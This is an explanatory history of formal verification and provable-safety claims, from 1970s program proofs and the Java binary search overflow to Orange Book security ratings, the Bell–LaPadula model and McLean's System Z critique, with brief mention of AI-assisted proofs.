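# Claims of provable safety: how they have been made, trusted and disputed, from 1970s program proofs to AI

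## What a correctness proof claims and what it leaves to trust

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software that checks each step, that a described system has a stated property. The system may be a program, a chip, a cipher, an aircraft's flight computer or, in recent proposals, an AI system. A test tries a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A program verifier works solely on the program's text, without running it, as Bertrand Meyer explains in a series for Communications of the ACM.

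In the late 1960s, researchers hoped for software that could check whether any program was correct. Jon Bentley later wrote in *Programming Pearls* ("Column 4: Writing Correct Programs") that, with few exceptions, such systems were still mostly talk, though the research had taught programmers a great deal about programming. Engineers, vendors and governments have nonetheless repeatedly made provable-safety claims, which are public statements that a system is "proved" correct, secure or safe. Critics have disputed these claims for nearly as long. In a well-known 1979 attack, critics argued that program proofs never get the social scrutiny that makes mathematicians trust a theorem.

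### The parts of a claim

A *specification* states precisely what property a system is meant to have. In Communications of the ACM, Meyer specifies that a program for looking up a value in a sorted list must return the position of an element equal to the value, or 0 if the list has no such element.

A *model* is the mathematical description of the program, chip or environment that the proof is about. Nobody can prove a theorem directly about a physical chip, so the prover writes down rules for how the chip behaves and reasons about those rules. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a method for verifying open-source software libraries. Its model consists of formal rules for RISC-V processors and for Linux processes that do one thing at a time.

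An *assumption* is anything a proof takes as given. *What the Proofs Assume* publicly lists the assumptions behind the proofs of seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system). One is that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, and its *kernel* is the small part that does the final checking. Lean is the checker that comes up most often today. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Ho, Fournet and colleagues let AI agents write most of their proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. They did not have to trust the agents, because Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. That holds only while the kernel is free of *soundness bugs*, errors that let a checker accept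 a proof of something false. The usual defence is an *independent checker*, a separately written program that checks the same proof. Lean's manual recommends one called nanoda for high-risk cases.

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the proved property to hold in practice. Some authors also count the specification and the models. *Granite* (2026), for example, lists these items for a verified processor: about 700 lines specifying part of RISC-V, definitions of input and output, models of the memory and the outside world, the kernel of the Rocq proof checker, and the program that prints the circuit in a hardware language. The processor design is not on the list because the proof covers it. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on a much shorter list instead of having to trust the whole design.

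### The general form, and four places where it fails

Every claim in this history has the same form, whether or not the people making it spelled it out:

> If assumptions A hold and model M describes the real system, then property P holds in every run that M allows.

A small function from Ho and colleagues' paper illustrates each letter. It returns the remainder when a number x is divided by 3,329, a prime that the encryption standard ML-KEM uses. P is that the function returns the right remainder and does not crash. The stated part of A is that x is below 6,658, twice the prime. M is a translation of the function from the programming language Rust into Lean. One short theorem covers every permitted x.

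None of this is controversial among specialists. According to Hamilton's reading notes in *Shelves of Technical Books* (2002), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie acknowledges the main limits in the first chapter of *Mechanizing Proof*, his history of the field. The specification may miss something that safety required, and a physical computer may differ from even the most detailed model of it. MacKenzie thought everyone involved would acknowledge that deduction alone cannot settle either matter.

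So a claim can fail although the logic of the proof is sound, or appears so. There are four places where this happens:

1. Wrong property: P is not what people wanted.
2. Wrong model: M does not match the system.
3. False assumption: something in A does not hold where the system runs.
4. Faulty checker: the software accepted a proof that it should have rejected.

The SymCrypt work illustrates how the proved property can fall short. Ho and colleagues proved that the code computes the right outputs, but not that it resists leakage, so an attacker who measured how long the code takes might still learn a secret even if every output was correct. They acknowledge this, and SymCrypt's developers look for leaks with other tools. OSS-Verify, as *Pre-QED* describes it, has a different limit. It takes the specification from a fuzz harness, a small program written to feed a library many odd inputs, so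 the proof covers exactly the calls the harness makes and gives no guarantee for programs that call the library differently.

In mathematics too, people have to compare the formal statement with the mathematical claim, because a proof checker such as Lean does not. As Hickey (2026) writes in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) discusses an example, OpenAI's Lean-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof concerns fluids driven by an outside force, whereas most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without one.

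seL4 also provides an example of a model that does not match the real system. The proof that secrets do not leak requires the hardware model to include every channel through which information could travel, but seL4's developers write in their list of assumptions, "We know this not to be the case." Timing is one channel the model leaves out. Although the developers list this as an assumption, a wrong model is logically little different from a false assumption, because anyone can restate a gap in the model as an extra assumption that the gap does not matter. The difference is large in practice because a user can check an assumption that someone has written down, but has no reason to look for a mismatch that nobody has noticed.

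According to American Scientist, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that applying proof to software is a "category mistake" because programs exist among imperfect physical objects. The seL4 developers accept that premise, writing that some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that their predictions no longer hold if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. But that doesn't seem to me enough to conclude that verification is doomed. A theorem about a good model still rules out many ways the real machine could go wrong, and reviewers can use it to decide where to look for the rest.

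A proof's assumptions often turn out to be false because of how the system is deployed. If a buyer runs seL4 with an unverified driver for a device that writes directly to memory, that device may overwrite the kernel, and the theorem no longer applies. According to seL4's page on its proofs, not all properties are available on all platforms, so a customer may be relying on a property that was proved only for a different platform.

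The seL4 developers think a faulty proof checker is much less likely to cause problems than the assumptions they list, and they advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about those assumptions. Still, soundness bugs have been found in Lean and other systems. Even the strictest procedure in Lean's manual, which rechecks a proof where possibly malicious code can't interfere, requires the user to trust that no single bug affects all the checkers it uses.

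### Binary search

Binary search is among the smallest programs that people prove correct. It finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Two numbers, low and high, mark the ends of the part still being searched, and the program computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2, rounded down.

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that if the value is in the list, it lies between positions low and high. This is true at the start because the stretch from low to high is the whole list. If the middle element is smaller than the value, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted. Low can therefore move just past the middle without excluding the value, and the same reasoning works for high when the middle element is larger. Every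 pass removes at least the middle element, so the loop must end, either with the value found or with an empty stretch, which means the value is not in the list. The argument needs the midpoint to lie between low and high, which is always true for ordinary integers.

Bentley published a correctness proof of a binary search program in 1983 and again in *Programming Pearls*, and he also tested the program. Joshua Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006) reported that Bentley's program had a bug. Bloch had written the Java library's version, which contained the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

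The trouble lies in the addition. A Java integer of the standard size cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. When a sum goes past that limit it wraps round to the negative end of the range, which amounts to subtracting 4,294,967,296. With low at 1,200,000,000 and high at 1,300,000,000:

- the true sum is 2,500,000,000, which is too large;
- the machine's sum is 2,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,794,967,296;
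- the machine's "midpoint" is half of that, −897,483,648.

The right answer, 1,250,000,000, would have fitted. No list has an element at a negative position, so Java stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

That pair of numbers shows the arithmetic, but a search of a whole list would crash before reaching it, because low could get to 1,200,000,000 only after an earlier midpoint whose sum had already overflowed. A bug report of 11 May 2004 kept by OpenJDK (2004) describes a case that a user hit. The list has 1,100,000,000 elements, and the value is in the last place. The first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth, low is 1,065,625,000 and high is 1,099,999,999. Their sum, 2,165,624,999, wraps to −2,129,342,297, and halving that and rounding down gives −1,064,671,149, the position in the crash report. Two days after Bloch's post, a Red Hat developer, green (2006),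 reported in *Arrays.binarySearch broken for large arrays* that running the same test on the GNU project's Java library gave the same number.

Of the four places, the model is the one that failed. The property was the right one, no proof checker was involved, and Bentley's reasoning is valid for mathematical integers. But Bentley described the faulty line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, which is false for the machine's integers. If Bentley had written "assume that the list has fewer than about a billion elements", the same bug would count as a false assumption, which a programmer with a longer list could have checked.

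Bentley came closer to this than accounts usually acknowledge. In the first exercise of the *Programming Pearls* chapter, which the blogger selavy reproduces, he calls the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asks how the reader would prove the absence of run-time errors, including "word overflow". Writing in Communications of the ACM, Meyer calls these words prescient, but Bloch's post does not mention them.

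The fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which stays within the permitted range. Bloch also offered a version for C, which he corrected in 2008 after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that it relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined. Like the original bug, this error came from assuming behavior that the language does not guarantee.

Bloch concluded that programmers must test as well as prove. That is sensible, but Bentley had tested, and in the 1980s nobody had a list of a billion elements to test with. A more direct remedy is to include the machine's integers in the model. Aeneas, the tool that Ho and colleagues use to translate Rust into Lean, treats each addition or multiplication as a step that may fail. To prove the theorem about the remainder function above, the user must therefore show that the multiplication does not overflow and that the subtraction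 does not go below zero. A proof of the old binary search in this model would fail at low + high unless the user limited the length of the list or changed the line.

### Who hears the claim

Specialists, certifiers or buyers, and the public hear the same result in different words. Ho and colleagues write for specialists and devote a section to what they trust, including the Rust compiler, two translation tools, Lean's kernel, hand-copied descriptions of processor instructions, and callers who respect the stated conditions. They give nearly the full claim, "proved under A about M", to readers who may look for gaps in it.

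Certifiers and buyers have to decide whether to accept a product. *Certification* is an authority's decision that a product meets a standard and may be used or sold. Some schemes grade products by *assurance level*, based on how much evidence, up to formal proof, they required. Others require a *safety case*, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Few certifiers or buyers can redo a proof, and they are given a shorter account instead. On its page for adopters, the seL4 project says its kernel "behaves precisely as specified" and advertises proofs of properties up to "absence of information leakage". The page's one-line summary of the assumptions lists assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware and devices with direct memory access. The assumption about leakage channels, the one the developers know to be false, appears only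 on the separate full list.

Lack of space is only part of the reason for this. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) argued that commercial and regulatory settings tempt specialists to claim certainty, and that specialists should resist.

Public accounts of a proof often keep the word "proved" and drop the conditions attached to it. *An Aside on Program Correctness* (2000), a set of University of Washington slides for a general computing class, states that one can prove binary search "will always find the desired value". This is true of the algorithm on integers of unlimited size, but it was false at the time for the version in Java's library, and a beginner had no way to tell the two apart. The same slide does raise the question of whether a specification covers all the circumstances of use.

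An abstract can shorten a claim that the body of the same document qualifies. Hickey's abstract calls machine verification an "incorruptible referee" for a project that ran from application code to a RISC-V processor. The body explains that machine verification cannot check whether the specification is what the human wants, or whether a reader understands what was proved. It also reports that in the design first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and that AI agents wrote the descriptions for the rest. Hickey says the figure's scope must be stated "with every telling of this number".

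MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, proposed that doubt about a technology is high among the people who produce the knowledge, lowest among those who are committed to the technology but did not build it, and high again among outsiders who distrust it. On that account, buyers and programme managers are the most likely to forget the conditions attached to a proof. Lahsen's study of climate modellers complicates this account, because the modellers were sometimes worse than the models' users at seeing the models' flaws. The binary search overflow fits Lahsen's finding rather well, since it was reported in 2004 by a user with a very long list.

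## The first program proofs and the attack on them, 1967–1979

Most later program proofs build on two papers, Robert Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) and Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Floyd attached assertions, which are statements about the values of the variables, to points in a program, and showed how to prove that each one holds whenever the program reaches that point. Hoare recast the idea as a small set of logical rules. Their basic unit, now known as a Hoare triple, has the form {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The midpoint line of binary search gives an example:

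> {low ≤ high} mid := (low + high) / 2 {low ≤ mid ≤ high}

To prove this triple, the prover replaces "mid" in the right-hand assertion with the expression that the command assigns to it, then checks that the result follows from the left-hand assertion. It follows because the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, lies between them. With Java's integers the triple is false, for the reason Bloch reported. Another rule joins triples. If C leads from P to Q, and D leads from Q to R, then C followed by D leads from P to R. For a loop, the prover needs an invariant, as in the binary search proof. A triple covers only what is true if the program stops, so termination needs its own proof.

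Advocates hoped that such proofs would replace much of the work of testing. Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, expressed this hope in a letter that Communications of the ACM printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). He wrote that programmers before Floyd were like geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on some diagrams, and that after Floyd nobody should accept a program solely because it worked on a few test cases.

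### Errors in the published examples

By then there was already evidence that people make mistakes in program proofs too. Peter Naur published a short text-formatting program in 1969 with an argument that it was correct, and in 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart listed faults in it. *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies* (Gerhart and Yelowitz, 1976) reported errors and confusing points in various published algorithms, many of which were used as examples for teaching formal specification and proof. It sorted the errors into three kinds: faulty specifications, faults introduced while developing a program step by step, and faults that remained in a program despite a "proof".

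The faulty specifications are the most instructive, because a useless program can satisfy them:

| Task | What the specification required | A useless program that meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set J to 0 if A is prime, otherwise to 1 | If J is 0, no number from 2 to A − 1 divides A; if J is 1, I divides A | Set J to 2 |
| Sort a list | The list ends up in order | Set every element to 0 |
| Find a key in a table | Position I holds the key, or the key is not in the table | Write the key into position 1 and set I to 1 |
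| Build a magic square | All rows, columns and main diagonals have the same sum | Fill the square with 0s |

The prime test had been published to demonstrate what a mechanical verifier could do. Setting J to 2 satisfies the specification because neither condition then applies. The proof never used the stated assumption about the input, which was a clue that something was wrong. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought that a person proving the program by hand would probably have noticed this, but that someone who did not inspect the machine's proof might not. The magic square came from Gerhart's own thesis. The proof was hard, and Gerhart became so absorbed in it that she forgot the requirement to use the numbers from 1 to N². Gerhart and Yelowitz also tell of a professor who set the same incomplete problem as homework and received the all-zeros program from a student.

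These cases give no error rate, because Gerhart and Yelowitz came across the errors in their ordinary reading, not through a systematic search. Most of the errors were minor and easy to fix, and the sorting programs did sort. Gerhart and Yelowitz still valued the new methods for designing programs and thought the failures lay in verification. In *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, a report to NASA, Gerhart (1976) explains that the project was originally supposed to assess ways of preventing and detecting errors. The errors in influential papers were one reason for deciding that such an assessment was premature.

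### Why people believe theorems

In January 1977, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis presented *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* at a conference on programming languages. They said verification was "bound to fail" in its main purpose of dramatically raising confidence in a piece of software, but they still saw every reason to think that social mechanisms could make it more like real mathematics. They had dropped that hope by May 1979, when they published a rewritten version under the same title in Communications of the ACM (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979).

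Their argument starts from mathematics. On their account, a written proof is only one step towards believing a theorem. The mathematician explains it to colleagues and circulates a draft, referees read it, and other people restate the result, generalise it, use it and connect it with other fields. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that 200,000 theorems appear every year. Only a tiny fraction come to be understood and believed by any sizable group. In their view, mathematicians correct one another's errors without using formal logic.

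This is a good description of how mathematicians worked, and opponents accepted some of it. Edsger Dijkstra, in *A political pharmlet from the Middle Ages*, a furious reply to the 1977 version, agreed that communication between mathematicians is essential to their culture. But it doesn't follow that reading by colleagues is the only good ground for belief, and two of the paper's own examples suggest that it can be a weak one. Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the mistake. In the other, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error, though each had every reason to. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group produced another proof.

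*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) describes a later case in which readers gave up checking a proof. Thomas Hales used extensive computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After three years, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly, and Hales began a project to check it formally by computer.

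Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, draws the opposite lesson from the same case. Maryna Viazovska's proof of the related problem in eight dimensions needed no such check. Several mathematicians understood it within days, and within a week it had led to a proof for twenty-four dimensions. Lipton argues that a great proof explains and leads to new results, while a correctness check does neither. The buyer of a flight computer, however, wants to know whether the theorem is true and can do without the insight, even if Lipton may well be right about mathematics. Asperti and colleagues, following a suggestion of MacKenzie's, separate these two purposes of a proof. A machine can certify that a statement is true, while people look for an explanation of why.

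### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs get none of this attention. The proofs are long and shallow, they said, and nobody will interrupt a friend to explain one. In their scenario, an automatic verifier returns a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program. The 1977 version used the same ratio, about 66 lines of proof per line of program, and Dijkstra called it a caricature. That version also includes a story about a real program, a fast pattern-matching routine that Jim Morris wrote and proved correct for a text editor at Berkeley. A systems programmer who did not understand the routine later replaced it with a much slower one.

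W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, who wrote the longest of the November 1979 letters, answered with a story of his own. A colleague could not see why a short sorting program always stops. The program compares the elements at positions I and I + 1 of a list of 100. If they are in order, it moves one place right. If not, it swaps them and moves one place left, except at the left end, where it moves right. It stops when I reaches 100. Because I can go down as well as up, it is not obvious that it will ever reach 100.

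Maurer was about a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and turned back to tell the colleague. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order. Swapping two neighbours that are out of order lowers U by exactly 1. Now consider 2U − I + 99 at the start of each pass:

- with no swap, I rises by 1, so the total falls by 1;
- with a swap at the left end, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the total falls by 3;
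- with a swap anywhere else, U and I both fall by 1, so the total falls by 1.

The total is never negative, because I is at most 99 at the start of a pass. Since the total is also a whole number that falls on every pass, the loop must end. A list of 100 elements has 4,950 pairs, so the total starts at 9,998 at most, and the loop cannot run for more than about 10,000 passes.

So people do get excited about proofs of programs. De Millo and colleagues said in their reply, printed with the letters, that Maurer had confused algorithms with programs. They called the sorting routine "compact and clean and interesting" but doubted that anyone would mull over a report writer buried in an accounting package. They seem to have been right about this. Maurer agreed that nobody can really read the fully formal proof of even a short program, and the proofs of large systems are far longer.

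Maurer's better answer was that nobody has to read the proofs. People once translated programs into machine language by hand, and when compilers took over the job, programmers stopped reading the output and trusted the compiler. Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. In the 1977 version, De Millo and colleagues had already considered a person working with a machine checker, but dismissed the idea because the person would still make mistakes that no community would catch. This objection is weak, since the purpose of a checker is to catch mistakes of deduction. But the checker may have bugs too. Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, asked what would happen if someone ran a verifier on itself, and why anyone should believe the answer. De Millo and colleagues replied that the point was technically correct but did not necessarily make verification meaningless.

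Like a compiler, a checker needs readers and users before people should trust it. That effort would not be worth making for each proof separately, but it is for a checker that serves thousands of proofs. In this sense, the social process moves from the proofs to the tool. Asperti and colleagues, who think the social nature of proof and programming is beyond dispute, go further and expect proof assistants to make collaboration easier. These programs help people build formal proofs as well as check them. Asperti and colleagues also describe plans for shared online libraries to which anyone could contribute.

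### "VERIFIED"

De Millo and colleagues also worried about what people would do with a successful proof. A programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED", they argued, does not know the limits within which the program works or what happens beyond them. Designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect and thought they already saw it in Euclid, a language designed for verification. Euclid's designers had made no special provision for handling runtime errors, reasoning that "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs."

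Maurer replied that a proper verifier would never print that one word alone. It would also print the entry assertion, which states everything the proof assumes, and the exit assertions, which state what the program has done. Together these are very nearly the full claim, "proved under A about M", and they answer the worry about limits as long as someone has written the limits down. One limit that authors might leave out is the machine's word size, which a proof about a program in a high-level language can ignore. Maurer wrote that such a proof is incomplete until someone has also proved the translated program correct on the actual machine. Bentley published the binary search proof four years later without that second step.

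### When the program changes

Real programs change constantly, and changing a single line can break them. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof of one version is worthless for the next, and that nobody can build the proof of a large system from proofs of its parts. They saw no continuity between a textbook algorithm and a billing system that sends real bills.

Maurer called this one of the most important fallacies in the paper. A careless change can ruin a correct program, but a programmer who changes it carefully can keep most of the old proof, because each untouched subroutine still has the same entry and exit assertions. A main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and each proof uses only the other parts' assertions. This applies Hoare's rule for joining triples on a larger scale. Maurer admitted that some ways of passing data between subroutines caused trouble, and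 that proofs were "hideously expensive", at about $10,000 for a two-page program that prints cheques.

The answer was sound in principle, and by 2009 it had worked in practice. Asperti and colleagues list machine-checked proofs about hardware components, parts of operating systems, and a compiler that translates C into efficient machine code. These proofs refute the 1979 claim that it was basically impossible to verify any system "large enough and flexible enough to do any real-world task". Asperti and colleagues also list a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe had given a faulty proof.

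### How the paper fared

Many readers were delighted by the article. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote that it was the first in the journal he had enjoyed since joining the ACM in 1973. He said it had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

According to Lamport's later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the letter was a plea for the ACM to require an argument that a published algorithm worked, although it looked like a rebuttal of the paper. The ACM's rules for publishing algorithms, printed in the same issue as the paper, covered Fortran dialects, indentation and comments but did not require such an argument. In the note, Lamport credits the paper with some excellent observations but complains that it set a reasonable engineering approach against a version of verification held only by its most naive proponents, of whom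 there were "unfortunately, quite a few".

De Millo and Lipton discussed the paper in June 2021 at an online event billed as a debate. Perlis, their co-author, had died in 1990. Gasarch (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, reports that both speakers and the moderator, Harry Lewis, agreed with one another. They thought the paper's lessons probably mattered more than ever, since programs had grown from a hundred thousand lines to millions. When an audience member pointed out that verification researchers had won several Turing Awards, De Millo answered that prizes are a poor measure of success. Use in industry is a better measure, and on that the speakers had a point, because verifying large programs was still uncommon.

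The paper may have helped to cause that rarity, so it is hard to say how much the rarity confirms the prediction. According to Gasarch, funding for verification fell after 1979 and students were discouraged from entering the field. A computer science professor at Illinois, who had written a 120-page survey of verification, commented angrily that many people had lost their jobs because of a "hit piece", and Gasarch conceded that it might have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. Nobody in the exchange offers figures. The labour involved probably mattered as well. Estimates from 2008 and 2009 were that formalising mathematics took a week for each textbook page, or an hour and a half for each line. AI agents have since taken over much of that labour in projects such as SymCrypt.

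People on both sides still return to the argument. Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on the proof assistant Isabelle for decades, published a post called "Revisiting an early critique of formal verification" in March 2025, and De Millo and Lipton wrote a sequel to their critique in 2026.

### Who checks the specification

The objection that has lasted concerns specifications. A customer's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other without a proof. De Millo and colleagues added that real specifications are huge and unstable. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. When a program fails during development, people change either the program or the specification to make them match, so the two are no longer independent checks on each other.

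Other correspondents had met the problem at work. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that a specification precise enough for a machine is itself a program, about as long as the one it describes and just as likely to contain mistakes. Richard Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, 40 percent went on enhancements that users wanted and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Not every enhancement results from a bad specification, but judging by these figures, proving programs against their specifications would probably have addressed the smaller part of this work.

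According to the 1977 version, the step from specification to program must stay informal. Dijkstra answered that people had already derived programs formally from specifications. The 1979 version starts earlier, with what the customer wants, and his answer does not cover that step. Maurer accepted the point, writing in the letter that software correctness has a formal half and an informal half, and that "we have no way of proving what users want." A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. Maurer insisted only that the formal half is still worth doing.

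The objection matters more for some systems than for others. The claim that specifications are as big as programs is plausible for a payroll program but wrong for a sorting routine, whose specification has two clauses, or for a processor such as Granite. Where the claim holds, people who rely on a proof have to trust a long specification instead of a long program. The errors that Gerhart and Yelowitz found show that a short specification can also be wrong. They concluded that a specification should be tight enough to exclude trivial programs, which suggests that a reviewer could do a quick check by trying to write a useless program that satisfies it.

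Hoare later came to agree with much of this. In a comment that Gasarch quotes, he called himself the most mistaken of the researchers who had expected programmers to embrace formal methods with gratitude. He had found that software failures nearly always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. Lipton wrote in 2019 that he had mixed feelings about the 1979 paper, but he still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" At the 2021 event he said he had once shown that a program met its specification, but the specification turned out to be a tautology that any program would have met.

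## Security ratings that required proof, from 1973 to the Common Criteria

While De Millo and colleagues were arguing that nobody would read program proofs, the US Department of Defense was preparing to make proof part of a product's security rating. From 1983, a vendor could submit an operating system to a government centre, which graded it on a published scale. For the top grade, A1, the vendor had to supply a proof made with software the centre had approved.

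The department's worry began in the 1960s with time-sharing, which for the first time let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. This put one user's secret files on the same machine as another user's programs. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1967 speech by Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) on what a secure machine would need. He said some authority would have to approve the operating system, so its critical code should be small, and the most sensitive part had to be "certified as error free for all possible inputs and timing". Peters was still thinking of testing, not proof, and he expected good design to add at most about 10 percent to the cost of an operating system.

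By 1972, "tiger teams", who attacked systems to look for weaknesses, had broken into every system they seriously tried, even after expensive repairs. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, pointed out that surviving such an attack would not prove a system secure, because the attackers might have been unimaginative. He wanted a small core of code, called a *security kernel*, to check every request for data, and a mathematical model of what security means. An evaluator could then check that the kernel followed the model instead of guessing at attacks.

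### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The model that became standard came from the MITRE Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published its first version, and a fuller one followed in 1976. In the model, "subjects" (users and their running programs) have access to "objects" (such as files). Both have security levels, for example unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A state of the system consists mainly of these levels, a table of permissions, and a list of who is currently reading or writing what. The state is secure if every current access obeys three rules:

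- **Simple security property, or "no read up".** A subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification.
- ***-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down".** A subject that is reading one object may write to another only if the second is classified at least as high as the first.
- **Discretionary security property.** The table of permissions must allow the access.

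The *-property guards against Trojan horses, programs that do a useful job while secretly doing something else, such as copying classified data into an unclassified file. The military trusts a cleared officer not to do this with paper documents, but nobody can inspect every program. The *-property blocks the copying even if nobody has noticed the Trojan horse.

Bell and LaPadula also stated a result that they named the Basic Security Theorem. In plain words:

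> Every state of a system is secure if and only if the first state is secure and each step (a) adds no access that breaks a rule and (b) withdraws any existing access that would break a rule in the new state.

The proof is short. If one state is secure, the next can break a rule only through a new access or through an old one that has become improper, and the two conditions rule out both. The proof relies on an invariant, as the proof of binary search does. Bell and LaPadula thought the theorem important because it let a designer keep a system secure by checking one step at a time. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel following such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

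### What A1 required

In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed a security rating scale whose three highest levels differed mainly in how far the proof had to extend. Level 4 required proof that a detailed specification satisfied the security model. Level 5 extended the proof to the source code, and level 6 added an analysis of the machine code the compiler produced.

The tools and the people were not ready for levels 5 and 6. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and that there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 7 and 20 years to verify the roughly 10,000 lines of Pascal in the kernel of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer.

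Marvin Schaefer, who became the centre's chief scientist in 1982, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the first public draft had a class A2, "Verified Implementation", for products with proofs about their code. The drafters removed it because it made no sense to define a class that nobody could reach. The final text came out in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, soon known as the Orange Book because of its cover, and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985.

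| Class | What it required |
| --- | --- |
| D | Nothing (for products that failed the higher classes) |
| C1, C2 | Users control access to their files; at C2 the system also records what each user does |
| B1 | Security labels and "no write down", with an informal model of the policy |
| B2 | A documented formal model |
| B3 | "A convincing argument" that the specification agrees with the model |
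| A1, "Verified Design" | Proof, using an approved tool, that the top-level specification agrees with the model |

An A1 proof therefore showed only that the design specification obeyed the rules. The vendor offered evidence other than a proof that the code followed the specification.

In 1985 Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called verifying only a program's design a "travesty of mathematical proof". They wrote that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone has shown that the running program implements that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote and proved the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI, a research institute that had spent years designing a "Provably Secure Operating System", defended design proofs. He argued that a proof about code is irrelevant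 if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone has proved a whole system, the vendor is three or four versions further on. In his view, the quickest benefit comes from trying to prove the design and finding out what is wrong with it.

Neumann's argument is a good reason to do design proofs, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the finished product. What Boyer and Moore feared had also happened on an early project at the System Development Corporation, where specifiers and programmers raced each other and "code won". The programmers departed from the design without updating it, and the specifiers ended up deriving the formal specification from the code.

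The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network. It taught the programmers the notation and made the proof team check the design documents and later the code. On average, the proof team wrote and proved each specification about three times before being satisfied with it. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation, but the team still relied on careful reading to connect the proof to the code.

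### System Z

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory objected to the model itself, because he thought the Basic Security Theorem had given people confidence it could not support. In 1985, his *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* replaced the *-property with roughly its opposite, a rule that lets a subject write to objects at or below its own level. A program could then copy secrets into an unclassified file, such as, in McLean's example, the *Washington Post*. The same theorem still held for this model, with almost the same proof. Schaefer had thought of the reversed rule and challenged McLean to prove the theorem for it.

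Defenders could answer that nobody had proposed the reversed rule. McLean's next example, a system named Z, kept the real rules. It appeared on a computer security mailing list in June 1986 and later in print in *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987). Z can do only one thing. Whenever anyone asks for access to anything, it lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table, and grants the access.

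Suppose that a user with no clearance asks System Z for a top-secret war plan. After the step:

- the user and the plan are both unclassified, so the user is not reading up;
- every file has the same level, so nobody can write down;
- the table now allows the access, so the discretionary rule holds.

The new state and every later state are secure by definition, so the theorem applies in full to a system that gives anyone who asks access to everything.

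The theorem is correct, but its conditions cover only which accesses exist after a step, given the levels at that moment. They do not limit how a step may change the levels. The induction would work for almost any property of states that someone chose to call "secure", which is why McLean had called the theorem a property of how states are numbered and not of security. System Z satisfies the wrong property, just as the all-zeros program in Gerhart and Yelowitz's collection satisfied a faulty sorting specification.

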